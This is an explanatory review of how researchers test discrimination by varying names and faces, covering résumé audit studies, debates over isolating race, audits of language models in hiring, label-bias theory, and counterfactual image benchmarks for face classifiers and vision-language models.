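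People infer social class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents, who on average assumed that people with Black names had less education and income than people with White names. In one survey, respondents were told the person's degree and still placed people with Black names in a lower class, though the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Listing a degree on a résumé therefore doesn't fully remove the name's effect on perceived class.

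Names also suggest age and foreignness. *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggested an age, and that people were much more likely to read the older-sounding ones as White than as Black. In the survey for *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), respondents were about 20 points less likely to think a person was a US citizen when the name was Hispanic than when it was White. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

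It is less certain whether employers act on these impressions. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names from less educated families received fewer callbacks. Within each of their four groups of names, those names received slightly more, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. However, each group had at most nine names, so a correlation would have had to be about 0.7 or stronger to reach significance. Kline and colleagues had 19 first names per group and about 1,100 applications per name, and they also found no sign that employers treated names within a group differently.

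That is better evidence, but both checks compare names only within the same race. If every Black name on the list suggests a lower class than every White name, neither check will detect it. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their survey, with little overlap between the class ratings of most Black names and those of most White names.

Experiments on politicians have produced conflicting results. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, wrote to state legislators under different names and found that the class a name suggested was related to the reply rate, even among names of the same race. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, found no such relationship. They used many more names but measured class from public records, whereas Landgrave and Weller asked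 people what the names suggested to them. People's impressions are closer to what a legislator would act on, though Landgrave and Weller used only twelve names.

The choice of names may also help explain why some repetitions of the 2004 experiment fail. In a 2016 audit discussed on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers sent 10,484 résumés and did not find the racial gap. Gaddis notes that this was one of three audits of for-profit colleges that ran at about the same time, in many of the same cities, and reached different conclusions about race. Each used different names. One paired generic or White first names with Black last names and found no discrimination, as expected if few employers noticed the cue. The audits also differed in other ways, so the choice of names is only a plausible explanation.

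The usual remedy is to use many names per group and test them on people first. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues published ratings of 600 full names for this purpose, and advise researchers who want to isolate race to choose names that match on everything else. Using many names prevents one odd name from deciding the result, but it does not remove an impression that all the names in a group share. Matching names on class can remove that impression, though it pushes researchers toward Black names that fewer people recognise as Black.

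### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Calling class a confound assumes that it is separate from race. Several scholars doubt that it is, and they disagree about what a names experiment measures.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as name, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour. A researcher cannot assign someone a race, but can change one of these elements and observe the effect. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proposal as the claim that racial discrimination occurs if any of the elements causes worse treatment. On this view, a callback gap between Emily and Lakisha is direct evidence of discrimination. An experiment that varied the applicant's address instead could find a different gap without contradicting the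 result for names.

Police reports can contain many cues to a person's race. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from reports with the names, stated race and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, found that it was still possible to predict an arrested person's race from the rest of the text. Removing locations and further physical details eliminated 43.1% of the remaining predictive signal.

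The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of race cannot be separated. If a researcher changes an applicant from Black to White but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree no longer mean the same thing, because part of their meaning came from the applicant's being Black. If such things help to make up race, no experiment can change race while holding them fixed.

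Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu conclude that causal models cannot represent the way race explains how people are treated. On this view, the 3.2-point gap is not the effect of race with all else equal. To use the gap as evidence of discrimination, a researcher would also need an account of what these names mean in American society and why it is wrong to treat people differently because of them.

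This is awkward for the law as well as for social science. Mossé and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's instruction, in a 2020 sex discrimination decision, to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In reply, they keep the causal test but describe race at a different level from its elements. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, both crimson and red cause the peck. Red is still a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade.

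Race could work in the same way. The researcher first states which lower-level features make up race, a list called an alignment. Race causes worse treatment if changing race through those features changes the outcome. Researchers can then disagree openly about what belongs in the alignment. If it includes the class associations of Black names, the whole callback gap is an effect of race. If it leaves them out, those associations are a confound, and the experiment needs names that match on class. The theory does not settle which list is right, and according to the paper, the choice requires moral judgment.

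The theory does add a condition that experiments can check. Mossé and colleagues would accept race as a summary of several features only if changing any of them has roughly the same effect. Similarly, "red" would be a poor description of what made the bird peck if it pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet. A names experiment changes one feature, so it cannot show whether changing the others would produce the same gap.

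### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared several cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), though they did not set out to test that theory. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three language models: GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on race or sex.

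The researchers indicated the user's race in four ways. They gave the user's first name in a note to the model, stated the user's race in a note, inserted an earlier conversation by a real person of that race, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue moved the answer compared with the same prompt without a cue. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts that two cues for the same group produced across the same prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns matched perfectly.

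| Cues compared, same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The 0.99 correlation between the lists isn't strong support for using pre-tested names, because Black and White names also moved the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the agreement between the lists therefore reflects the effect of including any name in the prompt. Using more names would make such a test more repeatable without making it a better test of race.

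The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users did clearly better with at least one cue and clearly worse with another. Tonneau and colleagues then took the direction that most cues agreed on in each combination and counted how often a single cue gave the opposite direction, which for race was in 32.4% of comparisons. The majority is only a reference point and could be wrong, but two auditors who used different cues would often have reached opposite conclusions.

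One reason is that the models seldom connected the subtler cues with race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated it, but for only 9 to 36% of those with a Black name, depending on the list, and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. Gaddis's human respondents recognised 75% of Black first names as Black. The comparison is rough, because the models could answer "Unknown" and the race a model reports may not match what affects its advice. Still, a names test may find no gap because the model seldom connected the names with race.

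The other reason is that the cues changed more than race. Dialect altered the question's grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation added length and new topics. OLMo2 never inferred that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A Black user who writes in that dialect would still receive different advice. Whether that counts as racial discrimination depends on whether dialect is one of the features that make up race.

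Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, checking what else each one changes, and reporting the results for each cue separately. By the standard of Mossé and colleagues, the results also suggest that "race" poorly summarizes what these models respond to, because the features that are supposed to make it up have such different effects.

### From a name to a face

A photograph makes race much harder to miss than a name does, but it also brings back a problem with live testers, who are hard to match on everything except race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues warn that images may carry even more unintended information than names.

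A name may hint at someone's age, but a face shows it, along with how attractive the person is, whether they are smiling and how carefully they have groomed themselves. Photographs also differ in lighting, sharpness and background. Researchers can ask people to rate photographs and then pair those with similar ratings, as they do with names.

Software can now edit a photograph to change only the face, leaving the clothes, lighting and room the same. The researcher still has to decide which features to edit. Changing skin colour alone may not make a White applicant look Black, just as a Black last name alone may not make employers think an applicant is Black. If the researcher also changes the hairstyle, the new hairstyle might cause a lower score, and the researcher has to say whether that effect is a confound or part of what the test is meant to measure.

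## Teacher applications read by language models, and what a gap proves

Changing the name on a résumé is even easier when a language model does the screening, and several researchers tried it soon after such models could rate applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed the names on real applications for teaching jobs and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants. Those models are now old, and other experiments have produced conflicting results about which groups language models favour. A theoretical result from 2026 also limits what a gap can prove, because a model can score men and women differently even if it was trained on decisions that were fair to both.

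### Eight versions of each applicant

The researchers used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications to a large school district in Texas. They kept the 801 applicants who had sent a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. Of these, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. Each model received a job description and transcripts of the videos, but no pictures. It had to summarise the applicant's qualifications, then give ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

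Before changing any names, the researchers calculated impact ratios, which some laws on hiring software require. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the district had hired only applicants whom the model GPT-3.5 rated 5, it would have selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, it would have selected White applicants more often, and men and women at nearly equal rates. With a cut-off of 3, the rates for all the groups would have been nearly equal.

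These ratios were too imprecise to support any conclusion. Only about 80 of the applicants were Hispanic. If a fifth of them received a 5, the ratio for that group depended on 16 people, and four more or fewer would have changed it by a quarter. A larger sample would have fixed the imprecision, but not the harder problem that an impact ratio compares different people. The women in this pool may have been better qualified than the men.

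The result also depends on the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues repeated the calculation for eleven models, almost all had at least one cut-off that could raise concerns under the "four-fifths" rule, a federal rule of thumb that flags ratios of 80% or lower. Some models give lower scores than others. Claude Instant, for example, gave no minority applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cut-off was zero.

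The correspondence experiment removed the differences between applicants by using eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Each model rated 6,408 applications in total. The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have revealed the applicant's group.

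Everything else came from the real applicants, so the test applications had nearly the same range of quality as the district's own. This should largely avoid Heckman's problem of unequal spread.

The researchers also checked that the models recognised the cue. When asked, most models identified the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time. In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 connected Black names with race far less often, but the two experiments used different questions and different names. Gaebler and colleagues trained a statistical model on voter records and used the twenty full names that it rated most typical of each group. Such names make race hard to miss, but they may also suggest social class more strongly.

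### Small gaps in favour of women and minorities

The models generally rated the female versions above the male ones, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the White ones. The racial gaps were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. If an employer hired everyone who scored above a cut-off, hiring rates would differ by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs.

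Mixtral 8x7B, one of the Mistral models, gave unusable replies to a quarter of the applications, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian versions than for White ones. Its ratings are therefore weaker evidence than those of the other models, which rarely failed to answer.

The researchers then varied the task for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interview transcripts, and replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. They also told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination. The gaps persisted each time, so an employer cannot rely on an instruction in the prompt to remove them.

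Gaebler and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other jobs, tasks or applicants, and that some earlier experiments found gaps in the opposite direction. They also note that a test that changes names cannot detect every way a model might respond to race. If a system deleted all names before rating anyone, the test would correctly find that names had no effect, but the system could still mark people down for a dialect or a previous job that is common in their group. When the researchers deleted names, pronouns and similar cues, the impact ratios hardly changed, and software could still predict applicants' race and sex from the remaining text.

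The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the gaps come from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour, partly to reduce bias. The researchers did not test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

### Other experiments disagree about the direction

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. They randomized each résumé's name, experience, education and skills rather than using matched pairs. In a sample this large, the differences in quality average out.

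Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. A Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than a similar White man, and a Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points more likely.

The racial gap for men and women together was 0.07 points, so a test that ignored sex would have missed most of the penalty for Black men. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the effects of race and sex separately, so their averages could hide a similar pattern. An and colleagues later extended their experiment to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

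*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models with a design based on the large employer experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. The researchers used 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. After dropping incomplete records, they gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The researchers turned off random word selection, so the same input should always produce the same answer.

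The table gives results for eight of the models. Gaps are in percentage points; a positive racial gap favours White applicants, and a positive sex gap favours men. The flip rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Racial gap | Flip rate, race | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
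| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants and men. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, two did so weakly, and four had no clear racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on either race or sex.

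Changing the name can alter many answers and still leave a small net gap. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applications in a pair 2,803 times, but 1,382 of these favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black one, so the net gap was close to zero. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since any change of name might alter a borderline answer. The experiment did not include pairs with two White names, which would have shown how often that happens.

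The gaps are also hard to compare across models, because the models accepted applicants at very different rates. When a model accepts 91% of applicants, few are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. On the bell-curve scale that Neumark uses, the 2.12-point gap of GPT-3.5-turbo is about 0.13 standard deviations, while the 3.01-point gap of Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.08. By that measure GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased, although its gap in percentage points was smaller.

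Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because of changes in post-training. The evidence for the later models is good, but the only older model they tested was GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from it. It favoured women and minority applicants in the Texas experiment, and women but not Black men in the experiment by An and colleagues. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, whereas Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, so an update might explain part of the disagreement.

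Differences in the task might explain the rest. The Texas prompt contained a full job description and an interview transcript, and the model had to write a summary before giving its ratings. Gao and colleagues gave the model only the employer, job title, place and date of the advertisement, and limited its answer to one word. The form of the question can matter more than the applicant's group. In *Fragile preferences*, for example, the order in which two candidates appeared affected the choice more than their sex did.

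Findings about Black men also conflict. An and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, including models released in 2024, gave Black men lower scores, while Gao and colleagues found no later model that clearly favoured White applicants. Both could be right, because Gao and colleagues report the racial gap only for men and women together.

Other kinds of screening software can behave differently. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports an experiment on systems that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. White names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. These figures measure how often each group led, not by how much, so they cannot be compared with a gap in percentage points. But they rule out a general claim that AI screening now favours minorities.

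### How fair decisions can produce a gap

The models in these experiments were general-purpose products that had not been trained on the employers' past decisions. A company can also train its own model to predict how its staff would have scored an applicant. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that lower scores for women from such a model do not prove that it learned the staff's prejudice, although that is the usual explanation.

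They start with a formal definition of the gap. Let X be an application and h(X) the score that the model gives it. Let T be the manipulation, the procedure for rewriting an application, so that T(X, m) is the male version and T(X, f) the female version. The bias of the model under T is

bias_T(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))],

where E means the average over all applicants. A positive number favours men. If h is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, this is the same as the net gap. The definition also makes explicit that the result depends on T. A researcher who changes only names and one who also changes pronouns measure two different quantities, and the answers may differ.

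A model that handles text first converts each application into a list of numbers, its features. The simplest kind of model, a linear one, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its bias is then

bias_T(h) = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ,

where sⱼ is the average change in feature j when the female version becomes the male one, and αⱼ is the weight on that feature. A feature contributes to the gap only if it changes with the cue and also affects the score.

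The weights come from the past decisions. Let R be the list of features and Y the score that the staff gave, which is known as the label. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, produces the weights Var(R)⁻¹Cov(R, Y), so the whole formula becomes

bias_T(h) = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y).

Cov(R, Y) measures how strongly each feature varies with the score, and Var(R)⁻¹ adjusts for the overlap between features. Even when Y is fair, a feature that reveals sex gets a weight if it also correlates with something the staff rightly value and the model has no better source of information about that quality.

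Suppose an admissions office gives everyone 12 points, plus 2 for experience in public service, and ignores sex. Among the applicants, 60% of the women and 30% of the men have that experience, so women average 13.2 points and men 12.6. A model receives only one feature, which is 1 if the application refers to the applicant as "he" and 0 if it uses "she". With equal numbers of men and women, the variance of this feature is 0.25 and its covariance with the score is −0.15, so its weight is −0.15/0.25 = −0.6. Changing "she" to "he" raises the feature by 1, so the bias is −0.6 points. The model scores an applicant 0.6 points lower for being a man, even though the office ignored sex.

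If the model also receives a feature for public service, least squares gives that feature a weight of 2 and the pronoun a weight of 0, so changing the pronoun has no effect. The first model had a gap because the pronoun served as a proxy for the missing feature.

This is statistical discrimination, and it wrongs some individuals. The office gave 14 points to a man with public service experience, but the first model predicts 12.6. The office gave 12 points to a woman without that experience, and the model predicts 13.2. The model wrongly ranks the woman above the man because of their sex.

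### The admissions data

Isley and colleagues tested the theory on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers used commercial software to convert the essays, résumés, reference letters and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They then trained a linear model to predict the officers' scores, leaving out explicit information about sex. To make male and female versions of the applications, they changed names, pronouns, titles, family terms such as "daughter", and membership in single-sex organisations. They took the new names from past applicants from the same country.

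The model's baseline bias was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, so it scored the male versions lower. The paper does not define the ±. If 0.56 is a standard error, the gap could easily be due to chance. If it is a 95% margin of error, the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. Either way, the estimate is too imprecise to prove much on its own.

The researchers doubt that the officers were biased against men. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 specific criteria, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of each reference, and used a language model to extract them from the applications. Among applicants alike on these criteria, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.41. A model trained on these criteria had almost no bias. The most likely explanation is that the 1,000 numbers did not capture some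 relevant qualifications that women had more often, and that cues to sex served as a proxy for them.

That explanation depends on the criteria being fair. If referees wrote warmer letters about one sex than about equally good applicants of the other sex, adjusting for the strength of the letters would hide the difference. The researchers treat the officers' scores as the truth in the experiment, but acknowledge that the scores may be biased.

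They also studied what happens when the labels really are prejudiced. They added an average of b points to every man's score, took the same from every woman's and retrained the model. In theory, its bias should then be

−0.64 + 2b × 0.91.

Men gain b and women lose b, so the difference in treatment is 2b. The factor 0.91 measures how well the features reveal sex. Switching an application from female to male raised its estimated probability of coming from a man by 0.91 on average. With b = 1, the formula predicts a bias of 1.18 points in favour of men. The measured bias broadly followed the predictions. At b = 2.5, a program that admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score would have admitted almost no women.

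At b = 0.35, the formula's two terms cancel and the gap disappears. Officers who gave men an unfair advantage of 0.7 points over women would therefore have produced a model that passed the test. So neither passing nor failing the test shows whether past decisions were prejudiced.

Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a hiring tool Amazon developed, which penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most accounts blame prejudice in the company's past hiring, but a model that lacked some relevant facts about applicants could have learned the same penalty from fair decisions. It is hard to tell from the model's behaviour alone which explanation is correct.

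### The remedy depends on the cause

A gap still shows that the model treats some people differently because of the cue. The source of the gap may therefore matter little to a lawyer who wants to show that the software treats people unequally. It matters much more to an employer accused of past prejudice and to anyone trying to fix the model.

One way to guarantee a gap of zero is to score both versions of every application and use the average. In the invented example, everyone would receive 12.9 points, so women would average 0.3 points less than they had earned and men 0.3 more. Similarly, with the real applications, the averaged model selected far fewer women than the model based on the 396 criteria did, and a weaker class overall. It adjusted for a bias that the officers' decisions did not appear to contain, and qualified women lost places as a result.

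Deleting the cues also guarantees a gap of zero for those cues, but other cues remain. Given one random man and one random woman, software could tell which was which from the original features 99.6% of the time. After the researchers replaced names and made pronouns neutral, it still succeeded 81.3% of the time. A model trained on prejudiced scores can use the remaining cues to reproduce the prejudice.

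Isley and colleagues instead recommend giving the model only the relevant facts. The model that used only the 396 criteria had almost no bias at any level of added prejudice, and the classes it selected were the best qualified and had the most equal numbers of men and women. This approach takes a lot of expert work, and the evidence comes from one program.

A model can also judge applicants badly without producing a gap. In another trial, the researchers added points for degrees in business, economics and engineering, which men held more often. The model learned to overvalue those degrees, and the quality of the selected class fell as the advantage grew. The measured bias stayed near zero because changing an applicant's pronouns does not change the degree.

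The formula describes models trained to predict a known label, so it does not directly explain the gaps in GPT-3.5 or Llama, though the definition of bias still applies to them. Nobody trained GPT-3.5 or Llama on the Texas district's decisions, so their gaps are no evidence of whether the district was fair.

Missing facts are likely to be a bigger problem when a model judges a photograph. Changing a pronoun alters a few words in a long application that also lists degrees and jobs, whereas changing the face in a portrait alters much of what the model receives. A portrait also contains almost no direct evidence of competence, so the model has to infer nearly everything an employer would want to know from what it has learned to associate with faces.

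## Generated faces: the first matched pairs made of pictures

Researchers were comparing how software treats different faces years before they could change a face without changing the rest of the picture. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three Nordic and three African countries. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. No program mislabeled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

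These programs don't judge anyone's merit, and their error rates can't be compared with hiring scores, which usually have no right answer to check against. But as in a hiring test, the question is whether the trait itself caused the difference in results. The photographs showed different people, so the groups could differ in more than skin colour.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, assembled a near-copy of the collection. The pictures were uniform in pose, lighting and expression, which rules out some confounds, but hair varied. By their count, 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. IBM's commercial classifier made these errors:

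| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| **Short hair** | 25% | 10% |
| **Long hair** | 8% | 0.5% |

The classifier made more errors on women with short hair, and dark-skinned women had short hair more often. But if dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as light-skinned women, the gap in error rates would have fallen only from about 15 percentage points to 11. Recolouring the skin in the photographs changed few of the classifier's answers, so the researchers suspected that facial structure and make-up contributed to the gap.

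### Steering a face generator

To vary one feature at a time, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated faces instead of collecting them. They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. Changing the numbers changes the face, but no single number stands for hair length or skin colour. The researchers found the right combinations and built the test in five steps:

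1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to describe each one's apparent sex, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smile.
2. For each feature, they fitted a linear model that predicts the description from the numbers. The weights in this model give a direction, and moving the numbers in that direction changes the feature.
3. They corrected the directions so that moving along one would not change the predicted values of the other features.
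4. They moved a random face to a neutral point and generated eight versions of it, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 of these grids, which they call transects.
5. They had people describe all 8,000 pictures.

The third step matters because some features change together. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Suppose a generator used only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the fitted models were

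femininity = z₁

hair length = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂.

The obvious way to lengthen the hair is to raise z₁ by 0.6 and z₂ by 0.8. This raises predicted hair length by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but it also raises femininity by 0.6. Raising only z₂, by 1.25, lengthens the hair just as much without changing femininity. The real correction does the same with many more numbers and features.

This works only as well as the linear models do, so the researchers had people check the results. Five people judged each feature of each picture, and the researchers treated their answers, not the generator's settings, as the truth. For instance, one face meant to be a woman's looked male to them. The researchers collected about 520,000 judgements in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total.

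They then removed pictures that looked fake or ambiguous, as well as children and teenagers, which left 5,335. Many grids must therefore have been incomplete, and the researchers did not compare the remaining pictures pair by pair. They estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of an error. Each x is 1 if the picture has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and its β is the effect of that feature with the others held constant. A β of 0.7 doubles the odds of an error, raising an error rate of 10% to about 18%.

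### Hair length or skin colour?

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers on public collections of faces instead of testing commercial products, because companies can change those without notice. They first ran the classifiers on their own copy of the parliament photographs. Both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had.

On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Sex, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all had clear effects, and the classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair than on women with longer hair.

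Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair. In the photographs, hair length varied with both skin colour and sex, so a classifier that treated short hair as a sign of a man would make many of its mistakes on dark-skinned women. A developer should therefore add pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race to the training set, rather than more pictures of dark-skinned women.

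The two teams disagree, however, about how many of the light-skinned women in the photographs have short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none, while Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46%, so they probably drew the line between short and long hair in different places. The IBM results also showed more errors for dark-skinned women, whether their hair was short or long.

If the cause is the shape of the face, this test could have missed it. StyleGAN2 tended to produce white-looking faces, and darkening such a face may leave its shape unchanged. The result therefore applies only to skin colour, which is narrower than race, and only to two research classifiers. It doesn't change the fact that commercial programs misclassified up to a third of the darker-skinned women in the photographs.

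### Unintended beards and earrings

The researchers also found that their generator sometimes added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair. Long hair might push a classifier towards "female" and a beard towards "male", so the two changes could cancel out. That may be why hair length seemed to make no difference for men. Because people had labelled the beards, the researchers could at least adjust for them in the regression.

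It could not adjust for earrings, which the generator tended to add when turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The researchers noticed this only after they had collected the labels. Suppose that dark skin raises the error rate for women by 6 points and earrings lower it by 10, and that half of the dark-skinned women but none of the light-skinned women wear them. With these invented figures, the measured effect of dark skin is

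6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1 point.

Most of the effect of skin colour has disappeared. Nobody knows how large the real distortion was, which leaves some doubt about the finding that skin colour hardly matters.

Later tools also change more than the intended feature. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of faces to test face recognition software, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. It changed one feature in each pair, for example by adding glasses or darkening the skin, and used other software to check the result. Of 26,733 pairs that looked natural and showed the intended change, only 11,821, or 44%, passed the check that nothing else had changed. When the researchers dropped that check, error rates rose for most combinations of feature and group, so without it they would have blamed the glasses for errors that had another cause.

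The automatic checks are unreliable. When people reviewed a sample, a majority agreed with the software on only 63% of the pairs it had accepted. Vision-language models checked the individual features, so using the same method to build a test of such models would be partly circular.

### Matched pictures for vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer open questions, so researchers could ask them about the jobs, status and character of people in matched pictures. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of 200 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. Each of its 50 scenes has four versions, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The researchers generated one version of each scene, requested variations with a different person, and checked by eye that nothing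 else important had changed.

The scenes were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and four models had to choose. An answer scored 1 if it named the job that men more often hold, −1 if it named the other job, and 0 for a refusal or any other answer. For all four models, answers about pictures of men scored significantly higher than answers about pictures of women. On questions about social status, three models rated white people higher, and the difference was statistically significant for two. When the models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation of a scene, their answers did not differ significantly by race.

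That last comparison used only ten scenes, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias. The models' free descriptions of the same scenes differed more by race and gender. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman.

Making PAIRS took a lot of manual work. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) automated the process with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a caption appears. Changing "White male doctor" to "Black female doctor" in the caption would normally change the room and the pose too. To prevent this, the researchers made the versions share, for some of the steps, the internal maps that link words to regions of the picture.

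More sharing keeps the pictures alike but can prevent the person from changing enough. The researchers therefore generated 100 candidates per caption with different amounts of sharing. They kept 170,832 of the 5.4 million candidates, about 3%. These form 13,824 sets of pictures of people at work, and the people within each set differ in race, sex or physical traits such as age and body type.

The researchers filtered the candidates with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and dropped sets in which CLIP could not reliably detect the intended traits. In a sample of 100 sets, 97.5% of the pictures that passed matched their captions, but this figure does not measure other changes between versions.

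Dropping faces that CLIP can't classify may leave a more stereotyped selection, just as choosing only the most recognisable names for a résumé test may. CLIP was also one of the six models that the researchers later tested.

### 57 million answers

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, showed these pictures to five open models and collected 57 million responses, plus a smaller sample from GPT-4o. One prompt asked for five keywords describing the person. Software then gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1, the estimated likelihood that the text was offensive. For each set of pictures, the researchers calculated

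MaxToxicity = highest score − lowest score.

In sets that varied race and sex, the average on the keyword prompt was 0.12 for LLaVA-13b, one of the open models, and 0.05 for GPT-4o.

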